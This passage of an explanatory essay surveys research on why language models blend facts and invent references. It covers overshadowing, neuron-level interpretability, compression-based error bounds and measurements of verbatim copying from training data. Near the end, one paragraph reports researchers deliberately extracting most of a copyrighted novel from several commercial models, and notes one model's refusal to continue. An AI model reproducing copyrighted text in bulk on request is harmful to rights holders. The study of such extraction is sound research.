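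The logarithmic law can hold only over a limited range, since the top of the fraction is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The 2024 study, which gave existing models further training instead of starting from scratch, shows this flattening. These are some of its error rates, in percent:

| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, places of invented events | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
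| Pythia 410M, places of invented events | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, random tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Pythia 1B, random tokens | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |

The first row is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the last row rises mostly before 25:1. Even so, the formulas fitted to random tokens predicted the error rates of models trained further on ordinary sentences with an average relative error of 8%, so they apply to some extent beyond random tokens.

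The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker. On random tokens, averaged over the four ratios, the error rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for one about 17 times as large. Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion weights each, reached about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size. The models in the 2025 study were also trained on fewer than 20 million tokens, which is very little for a model with billions of weights. These results don't show that larger models blend more facts overall, since larger models also store more facts.

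Is the rare fact still in the weights when the wrong answer wins? Often it seems to be. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time with a possibly overshadowed word masked. For "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?", they would mask "African". Answers that stay likely without the word, such as Yoshua Bengio, are suspect, so the method subtracts their scores:

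$$\text{new score}(y)=\log p(y\mid\text{full prompt})-\log p(y\mid\text{masked prompt}).$$

On a test with made-up facts, the method raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% without changing the weights. It can't add a missing fact, so in roughly a quarter of the cases the right answer must have been available to the model, but a wrong answer scored higher.

The same study also has an example that comes close to showing that longer prompts cause mixing. GPT-4o gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the box was opened. When a longer prompt described the box and its contents in more detail, but still specified that the cat was dead, the answer became 50%, as in the famous puzzle. But the added text was part of the puzzle's usual wording, so the wording rather than the length may have caused the change. This is a single example, and it involves a stored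 association rather than conflicting statements within the prompt.

### Do shared neurons cause blends?

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one of the key-value pairs from the last section. It responds to certain hidden vectors and adds its value to the output. If unrelated facts had to share neurons, the sharing would be an obvious cause of blending.

For years, most researchers thought such sharing was normal. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the best-known example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Because the directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another, but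 this does little harm if few of them occur at once. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible reason for a neuron to have several meanings.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. On re-examination, no later part of the network read that combination back out. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Neurons acquire odd-looking side jobs by extending what they already detect. For example, one that detected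 "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as a single job.

Work at Anthropic also suggests that two facts can share a neuron without interfering with each other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron correctly adds "John" in both cases.

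Other researchers dispute how tidy this makes a whole model. Goodfire's paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's expert neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. It also acknowledges that some neurons do have unrelated meanings. In *LLMs Are Not Already Clean, Part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. When the contributions of that many neurons are added together, the total can favor the wrong answer even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

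In *I Don't Expect Superposition in Transformer MLP Neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the hidden vectors that pass between layers, where the need for compression is greater, and not in the feed-forward neurons, where it would cause too much noise. The harmful link from "IN" to "utions" fits this view because it runs directly through the hidden vector and involves no feed-forward neurons. The two-fact table also fits, since it needs only overlapping keys.

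Shared neurons therefore look like a minor cause at most. The new findings also suggest that models should mainly blend related things, as in the overshadowing examples, where a model confuses a singer with a politician from the same country, or one AI researcher with another. Cammarata found that smaller image models, which have less room, used one neuron for many kinds of car. Such a neuron responds only to cars but doesn't distinguish between those kinds. None of these studies traced an overshadowing error through a model's neurons, so the link between the two lines of work is still a conjecture.

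### Why the model answers at all

Weak recall would do less damage if the model wrote "I don't know". Chatbots learn to write this, and a signal for whether a name is familiar seems to be part of what triggers it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. To search the hidden vectors, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. (Researchers adopted these tools largely because neurons seemed so tangled, although Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give an equally sparse description.)

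Across all four types, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, the known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity direction on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

Changing these signals changed the answers. Gemma 2 2B normally declined to discuss Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented details about him when the known-entity signal was turned up. Across 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-entity signal made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that signal's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer, while turning up the known-entity signal reduced them only slightly. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden vector itself, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1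 8B.

The unknown-entity signal also made the heads that normally extract facts from the name attend to it less. The model therefore appears to have something close to the "not found" response that the lookup lacks. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the version of Gemma without chat training, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training probably repurposed an existing signal.

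*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The Anthropic researchers replaced the model's feed-forward neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how these affected one another, and tested their hypotheses by changing the features in the original model. They found that the model refuses by default and that features for known entities suppress the refusal. When this mechanism misfires, the model can invent an answer. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this mechanism may not explain every invented answer.

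Such a signal is limited because it tracks the name rather than the particular fact. A researcher's name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model has stored nothing about that researcher's 2014 papers. The model can also be wrong about a familiar name. In an experiment with Arabic prompts, described in the forum post *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the steering still worked on this wrong answer. A model can also represent that a question has no answer without abstaining. *Abstention Geometry* found that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question is answerable separately from its tendency to abstain.

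### An invented reference

References are subject to all of these problems because each one combines several small facts that must belong to the same paper. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How Does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling*. The correct answer was Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

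The likely sequence is as follows. Both titles contain the words "scaling laws", so the two papers have similar keys. Kaplan's paper appears far more often in the training text, which makes its value stronger. Some attention heads raise the scores of researchers' names in general, others raise the scores of names connected with scaling laws, and both raise the score of "Kaplan". The phrase is familiar, so the model doesn't refuse to answer. Once the model has written "Kaplan", that name is part of the context, and any coauthors, journal or year it writes next will tend to fit Kaplan. Nobody has checked these steps inside DeepSeek-V3, but experiments on other models support each one.

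Other parts of a reference probably fail for different reasons. For example, Topaz and colleagues found references with the correct first author but invented coauthors. Running text usually shortens a list of authors to the first author and "et al.", so a model has many more chances to learn the first author than the fifth. It may then fill in the remaining authors with surnames common in the field, so the presence of real surnames is poor evidence that the model has combined two stored author lists.

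Journals and years are even less informative. There are few plausible years, and the names of the main journals appear thousands of times in the training data, so an entirely made-up reference will usually contain a real journal and a possible year. Titles are more informative because there are millions of them. A title that matches no real paper could combine parts of two real titles, but a model can also compose a plausible title from a field's stock phrases without drawing on any particular paper.

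A blend is easiest to recognize when its elements come from two identifiable papers, as with Tay's title and Kaplan's name. Even then, the model may never have stored the right author and may have guessed a famous one. The masking method can check this by masking the rest of the title, leaving only "Scaling Laws", and subtracting the scores of the names that stay likely, such as Kaplan. If Yi Tay then ranks first, the model had the right author available and a stronger association displaced it. If another well-known name ranks first, there was probably no stored author to displace.

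## Does lossy compression explain the errors?

Overlapping keys and unequal frequencies can explain why one fact displaces another. A more general explanation is that a model is like a lossy database, with much less room than its training text would need, so some of what it learned has to come out wrong. To test this explanation, it helps to specify what the model compresses and what gets lost.

### Prediction as compression

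Any program that predicts text can also compress it, by a method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a slice as wide as its probability. The slice for the actual token becomes the new interval, which the following token divides in the same way. At the end, the interval is as wide as the product of all the probabilities, and any number inside it identifies the whole text. Writing down such a number takes about

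$$-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

bits, where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. In the prompt about Ana and Ben, "Norway" had a probability of 93.6% and would cost 0.1 bits, while "Peru", at 4.7%, would cost 4.4.

Training minimizes this same sum, so a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at compressing it. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used trained models as compressors. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs better than the image format PNG (43.4% against 58.5%). But unpacking a compressed file also requires the model. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, so the file and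 model together are about 14 times as large as the original Wikipedia text.

This kind of compression is lossless. A bad prediction makes the file longer, but the text still comes back exactly, because the file supplies whatever the model failed to predict. A chatbot answering a question has no such file, only its prompt and its weights, so any loss must have happened earlier, when training turned the text into weights.

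### What the hidden vectors keep

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, described training itself as lossy compression. They used a theory called the information bottleneck, in which a good summary of an input keeps only what helps to predict the output. For a language model, the input $X$ is the text before a given point, the output $Y$ is the text after it, and the summary $Z$ consists of the hidden vectors. Conklin and colleagues estimated the ratio

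$$\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)},$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A ratio near 1 means that almost everything the vectors keep about the earlier text is useful for predicting what follows. Long sequences rarely repeat, so the estimates covered stretches of at most four tokens.

The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published copies saved throughout its training. In the version with 7 billion weights, the vectors first gained information about the text to come. After the prediction error levelled off, the vectors began to lose information about the text already read, and the ratio moved toward 1. The version with 1 billion weights went through only the first phase. Across 47 open models, a higher ratio correlated with better benchmark scores (0.52).

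So models do learn to discard information. But these studies measure how much information about nearby tokens the hidden vectors keep as the model processes text, not how many facts the weights store or how accurately. A model could discard a lot of useless wording at that stage and still name every capital city correctly.

### Facts seen but stored too coarsely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, addressed stored facts directly. They imagined $N$ possible questions, each with one of $K$ answers chosen at random. A learner sees the answers to $M$ of them, keeps at most $B$ bits, and then has to answer a question drawn from all $N$. It therefore sees a share $s=M/N$ of the answers and has $r=B/M$ bits for each. Wang and colleagues proved that

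$$\text{error}\ \ge\ s\,\delta^*(r)+(1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The first term covers facts the learner saw, and $\delta^*(r)$ is the smallest share of wrong answers that any storage method can achieve with $r$ bits per fact. The second term covers facts the learner never saw and can only guess, with probability $(K-1)/K$ of being wrong.

With ten possible answers, storing one exactly takes $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts without error. Suppose the learner sees 96 facts instead, which leaves 1.67 bits for each. The smallest possible error $D$ then comes from the rate-distortion formula, a standard result of information theory:

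$$\log_2 K-h(D)-D\log_2(K-1)=r,\qquad h(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

For $K=10$ and $r=1.67$, the solution is $D\approx 0.26$, since $3.32-0.83-0.82=1.67$. The learner must therefore get at least 26% of the facts wrong, or about 25 of the 96, even though it saw all of them.

There are $10^{96}$ possible lists of 96 answers, but 160 bits can distinguish only about $10^{48}$ of them. Each state of the memory therefore has to represent a huge number of lists and can match only one exactly. The term $h(D)$ accounts for which answers are wrong, and $D\log_2(K-1)$ for what the wrong answers are. The memory that gets the most answers right stores every fact a little unreliably. Storing 48 facts perfectly and guessing the rest would be worse, with about 45% of the answers wrong.

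The bound understates the storage the learner needs, because the 160 bits cover only the answers. Recording which 96 of the 5,000 possible questions have a stored answer would take roughly another 680 bits.

However, seeing more facts does not necessarily make the learner worse overall. Wang and colleagues calculated the bound for 5,000 questions and 160 bits. Going from 50 to 500 seen facts raised the minimum error on seen facts from 1.1% to 65.3%, but the error over all 5,000 questions fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.5%, because there were fewer questions the learner knew nothing about.

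They then looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching them made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit. They left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a set of small extra tables whose size depends on a number called the rank. These are the error rates of Qwen3-8B on facts it had been taught, in percent, where random guessing would give 90:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
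|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

Errors rise with the number of facts and fall with the rank, as the theory predicts. In a separate test of 8,192 questions, the error rate was 44.7% when every answer was independent, but 9.1% when the answers followed from about 820 underlying facts.

The weak point is the use of the adapter's rank to represent memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rank is only a stand-in, and the two seem to differ widely. By a rough count from the model's dimensions, even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights, while the 28,672 digits contain only about 95,000 bits, so the adapter should have had plenty of room. Many of the errors may instead reflect short training or the restricted form of an adapter. Each fact appeared just 20 times in training, whereas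 Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 appearances to reach 2 bits per weight. Rewording the question also raised the error of a 32-billion-weight model from 3.5% to 15.2% when it had learned only 512 facts. The model had evidently stored those facts, so the extra errors are failures to retrieve them.

### False claims accepted as facts

Wang and colleagues' learner must always answer. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved that a model with limited memory can avoid some errors, but not all, by answering only when it is confident.

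They start from the Bloom filter, a 1970 method for checking whether an item is on a list without storing the list. The filter begins as a row of zeros. For each item on the list, several hash functions (fixed formulas like those in Engram) pick positions in the row, and the filter sets them to 1. To check an item, the filter looks up that item's positions. If any of them is 0, the item is not on the list, and the filter rejects it. If all are 1, the filter accepts the item, although other items may have set those positions. The filter therefore never rejects an item on the list but sometimes accepts one that isn't.

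When the list is a tiny fraction of all possible items, any such filter that wrongly accepts a share $e$ of the others needs at least

$$\log_2\frac{1}{e}$$

bits per item on the list. An error rate of 1% costs about 6.6 bits per fact, and 0.1% costs about 10. Every further tenfold reduction adds another 3.3 bits. These small rates can still mean many errors, because there are so many more ways to be wrong than right. With a million true claims and ten billion plausible false ones, a 0.1% error rate lets in ten false claims for every true one.

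A language model can give a claim any degree of confidence, not just yes or no. Guo and Li proved that, under the standard training loss, the most memory-efficient strategy still uses only two levels. It gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a share $q$ of false claims that same confidence, and gives the rest zero. This again requires $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact. Middling scores are wasteful because, if no fact ever receives a score of 0.4, any claim with that score must be false. The model can then lower the score to zero and reduce its loss without using more memory.

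No confidence threshold can remove these errors, since any threshold that rejects the falsehoods the model accepts also rejects the facts. The result holds even if the model saw every fact in training and the training data contained no mistakes.

In one test, small transformers learned to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most other strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the learned ones. The information in the scores was within about 12% of the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. Guo and Li also trained adapters on Qwen3.5-2B to recognize 10,000 real book numbers or random 13-digit codes. The adapters came within 14 to 22% of the minimum. They stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable weight, compared with about 2 for the small models trained from scratch, which is another reason not to infer a model's memory from the size of its adapter.

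The known-entity signal described in the previous section is similar to a Bloom filter in that it separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If its memory is tightly limited, it should sometimes respond to an invented name as strongly as to a real one. Nobody has tested whether the theorem describes this signal.

### Facts seen once, and rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models cannot learn some facts from training, and that tests then reward them for guessing. This explanation does not depend on a shortage of memory.

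Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the first part precise for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of further birthday mentions would concern people whose birthday the text never gave. A model that has learned how often people state birthdays will state one for these people too, and with 365 dates to choose from, it will nearly always be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays before any chat training should therefore be at least about 20%. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The second term in Wang and colleagues' bound describes the same problem, but here the data provide an estimate of how much is missing.

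Chat training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most popular benchmarks give both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a score of zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it answers more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it declines to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues also had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer was penalized by one point.

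Kalai and colleagues concede that the argument about facts seen once does not explain invented references. Publications usually appear in several places, such as journals, bibliographies and their authors' web pages, so few should occur only once in the training data. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, which would again make storage the explanation.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This is compatible with Guo and Li's theorem, since a model that never answers makes no errors. The disagreement is over how much true information a model must withhold to avoid errors. If it cannot tell some false claims from true ones, it can avoid the false ones only by withholding true ones as well. Better grading can discourage low-confidence guesses, but it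 cannot give the model more memory.

### Rules and facts in one budget

In real knowledge, some facts can be derived from others. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, and a model that has learned the rule does not need to store the conclusion. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information a model takes from its training data into three parts: the rules, the facts that no rule can supply, and a useless record of which examples were in the training set.

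All three use the same limited number of bits. Suppose a model has 10 bits per fact and recognizes every true fact. The lowest possible rate at which it accepts falsehoods is then about 0.1%. If rules take up 3 of those bits, leaving 7, that minimum rises to 0.8%. Rules can also save space, as in Wang and colleagues' test with 820 underlying facts, so the net effect depends on how many facts each rule replaces.

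Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up facts of three tokens each (an entity, a relation and another entity), with 16, 256 or 6,400 rules for deriving new facts from pairs of others. With more rules, models of the same size accepted more false claims as facts, even though the number of training examples stayed the same. Larger models were less affected. The researchers did not measure how many bits the models used for rules and how many for facts, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the formula.

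### Why near neighbors, and why in larger models?

These theories make a good case that limited memory causes errors, but they explain much less about which errors occur. In Wang and colleagues' ideal memory, a wrong digit is equally likely to be any of the other nine. A Bloom filter wrongly accepts an item when its positions happen to coincide with those of stored items, which need not resemble it. The blends in the previous section, however, involved related people. The model replaced a singer with a politician from the same country, and Yi Tay with another researcher on scaling laws.

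The mismatch comes from assuming that facts are random, which makes every wrong answer equally far from the right one. Other kinds of lossy compression do produce near misses. Chiang's photocopier merged three labels because they looked alike. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay accompanying the 2026 paper, Conklin argues that language models have a similar tendency. On this account, training keeps what helps to predict text, so things that play similar roles end up close together, and the model fills in between them. The model would then tend to confuse similar things, but the essay offers no experiment on factual errors. The associative memory offers a possible mechanism, because similar keys produce the most crosstalk. The model could get some facts wrong because it lacks the memory to store them all, and overlapping keys could determine which wrong answers it gives.

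The effect of model size is harder to explain by lossy compression. More memory should mean fewer errors, but overshadowing increased with model size in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a pattern they had already called "inverse scaling" in their 2024 study. However, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that, with a fixed amount of data, larger models trained for longer invented fewer facts. Adding data raised the rate of invented facts, as one would expect if more facts had to share the same memory.

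The results may differ partly because these studies count different things. Zhang and colleagues counted only overshadowing, using pairs of facts designed to be easily confused. A larger model could make fewer errors in total but more overshadowing errors.

The theories also give only a minimum error, which training may not reach. In the overshadowing experiments, memory was probably not the limit. The training set had fewer than 20 million tokens, which contain at most about 320 million bits, while a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 14 billion bits at 2 bits per weight. The model had room for the entire training set and still gave the popular answer to the rare question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding patterns and therefore more likely to absorb a rare fact into a common one. If so, extra weights lower the minimum error but can also increase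 the generalizing that keeps the actual error above that minimum.

Nobody has yet tested directly whether lossy compression explains the errors. A test could train models of several sizes on the same confusable pairs, vary how often each pair appears, and count both total errors and those due to overshadowing. If the larger models stopped confusing the pairs after enough repetitions, the cause would be how training uses the model's memory rather than how much memory the model has.

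## How much of the output is copied from training text?

Claim (a), taken literally, is that a model writes by joining pieces of stored text. Limited memory and overlapping storage help explain why a model gets facts wrong, but they don't show whether it writes this way. When a model's training text is public, researchers can test the claim by searching that text for the model's output.

### Why the length of a match matters

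Copying is usually measured in n-grams, which are runs of $n$ tokens, words or letters. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training data. In their example, the training data consists of "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". One of the word's five letters is new, as are two of its four pairs ("oy" and "yd"), two of its three triples and both of its runs of four. In ordinary writing too, the share of new n-grams rises with $n$, from almost none for short runs to almost all for long ones.

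A short match between a model's output and its training text doesn't show that the model copied it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) searches web text for the words of songs and books, but ignores matches of fewer than five words because so many arise by coincidence. A good model can also produce a short run of words it has never seen. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% will produce a particular run of ten tokens 35% of the time, but a run of 50 only 0.5% of the time, and long stretches of real text are seldom that predictable.

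*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between copying and good guessing in OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. With greedy decoding, the model continued 7.5% of the training passages exactly for ten tokens, and about 1.8% of the later passages. Good guessing could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the ten-token matches. Over 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later passages, which turned out to have a copy in the training data.

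### Open models and new human text

People also quote and reuse stock phrases, so a count of matches needs a human baseline. Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the end of the Pile, the collection of 334 billion tokens on which the Pythia models were trained. The largest of these models, with 12 billion weights, wrote 500 documents without a prompt. These are the approximate shares of n-grams that also occur in the Pile, in percent:

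| Length of run | Pythia 12B | New human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 92 | 95 |
| 10 tokens | 7 | 2 |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0 |

The model repeated long runs of training text more often than people did, but 93% of its ten-token runs were new. Many of the long matches were software licenses and standard code. One 64-token run, from a license, occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

For every token, Merrill and colleagues also found the longest run of tokens ending there that occurs in the Pile. These runs averaged 6.2 tokens for the model and 4.7 for the human text. The model's writing can therefore be described as stored pieces stitched together only if the pieces are very short, and a new scientific paper could be described in much the same way. With pieces that short, most of what remains to be explained is how the model chooses the next one.

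Copying increased with model size, and increased sharply when the researchers lowered the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, which favors the most probable tokens, 29% of the ten-token runs occurred in the Pile. Training makes continuations from the training text more probable, so reducing randomness produces more of them.

A more recent count seems to show the opposite. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) searched two million training documents for 13-token runs taken from GPT-2 small's output and from human text held back from training. It found 1.4% of the model's runs and 2.7% of the human ones. But GPT-2 small is an old and tiny model, and held-back text is a doubtful baseline because web collections contain many duplicates. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the held-back documents they sampled from the Pile shared a 50-token run with the training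 data, so they used newer text instead.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

Companies rarely publish the data they train their chatbots on, so Aerni, Rando and colleagues used ten terabytes of web text as a substitute in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ordinary writing tasks and measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also occur in that text. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

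A string of 50 characters can be distinctive or a cliché, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so the comparisons between tasks are more informative than the averages. News articles about events the models could have read about in training had almost twice as much overlap as articles about later events, so memory must contribute to the overlap. Encyclopedia articles had an overlap of over 27%, while creative writing had much less.

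The median overlap with text on the web was zero for short stories and simple explanations written by people, but as high as 7.5% for some chatbots. Film reviews written by people had an average overlap of over 7%, mostly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the chatbots' answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In the most extreme cases, an answer consisted almost entirely of long snippets from several websites, as claim (a) describes. Aerni and colleagues also found chatbots that repeated a real quotation word for word but gave the wrong speaker or none. A quotation with the wrong speaker is a blend, even though its wording is authentic. These chatbots date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

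### Searching a whole training set

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the tool sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it.
2. For each position in the answer, it finds where the rest of the answer would belong in this sorted list. The longest match must be one of the two neighboring entries.
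3. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and displays the documents they come from.

The tool shows matches but does not measure how much the model copies overall. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose four things out of ten. The line with the calculation and its result, 210, also appears in the training data. But the model could have written that line whether it worked out the answer or remembered it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

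Exact search also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace was poor at tracing the source of code fragments longer than 15 tokens after their variables had been renamed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the sampling settings used, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed. Counts of exact matches can therefore be too low as well as too high.

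### Books that models hold almost whole

The strongest evidence for stored text comes from books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. At every tenth character of a book, they gave the model the next 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the following 50 exactly. To check the method, they ran it on a novel published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in the novel reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

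The table shows the percentage of each of two books that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on a collection that contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote out almost the entire novel when given only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and the chapter numbers. It had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. But for most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text passed even a lower threshold of 0.1%. Only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection passed that threshold.

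These results also depend on how much context the model gets. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of the book from openings of 50 tokens, but nearly 80% from openings of 800 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both how much of a book a model had memorized and how much a user could extract. They counted a passage as memorized if it was more predictable to the model than any passage in a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weights can evidently hold a lot of information about a book's wording that almost never appears in the output.

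Commercial models also store text from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, but that model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the figure is weak evidence of what its weights contain. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and in most experiments they recovered 10% or less. They were deliberately trying to extract the books, so their figures do not describe ordinary use.

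### Why some texts and not others?

Repetition in the training data seems to matter most. The seven largest models in the 2025 book study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that many websites repeat them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a model is more likely to repeat a string of words that appears often in its training data. In experiments cited in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorized output.

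Repeating a passage in the training text probably makes a model less likely to reproduce other texts correctly, because repetition also strengthens the passage's associations, and strong associations displaced rarer facts in the overshadowing experiments.

Larger models generally memorize more text, and newer versions of Llama memorize more than older ones of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, which are about the same size. Developers' training choices presumably explain part of the gap, and the other two models may have been trained on less of the book.

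No model can store all of its training text. At 3.5 characters per token, OLMo 2 32B's training data comes to about 16 trillion characters. If that text compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Llama 2, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The model's 32 billion weights can hold about 14 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. Even if the model stored nothing else, it could keep only around 1% of its training text word for word, or somewhat more if much of that text is repeated.

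### Which documents change an answer?

A model may depend on a document without copying any of its words. Influence functions are a way to look for this. They estimate how an answer would change if a particular document $z$ had more weight in training:

$$\text{influence}(z)\approx-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

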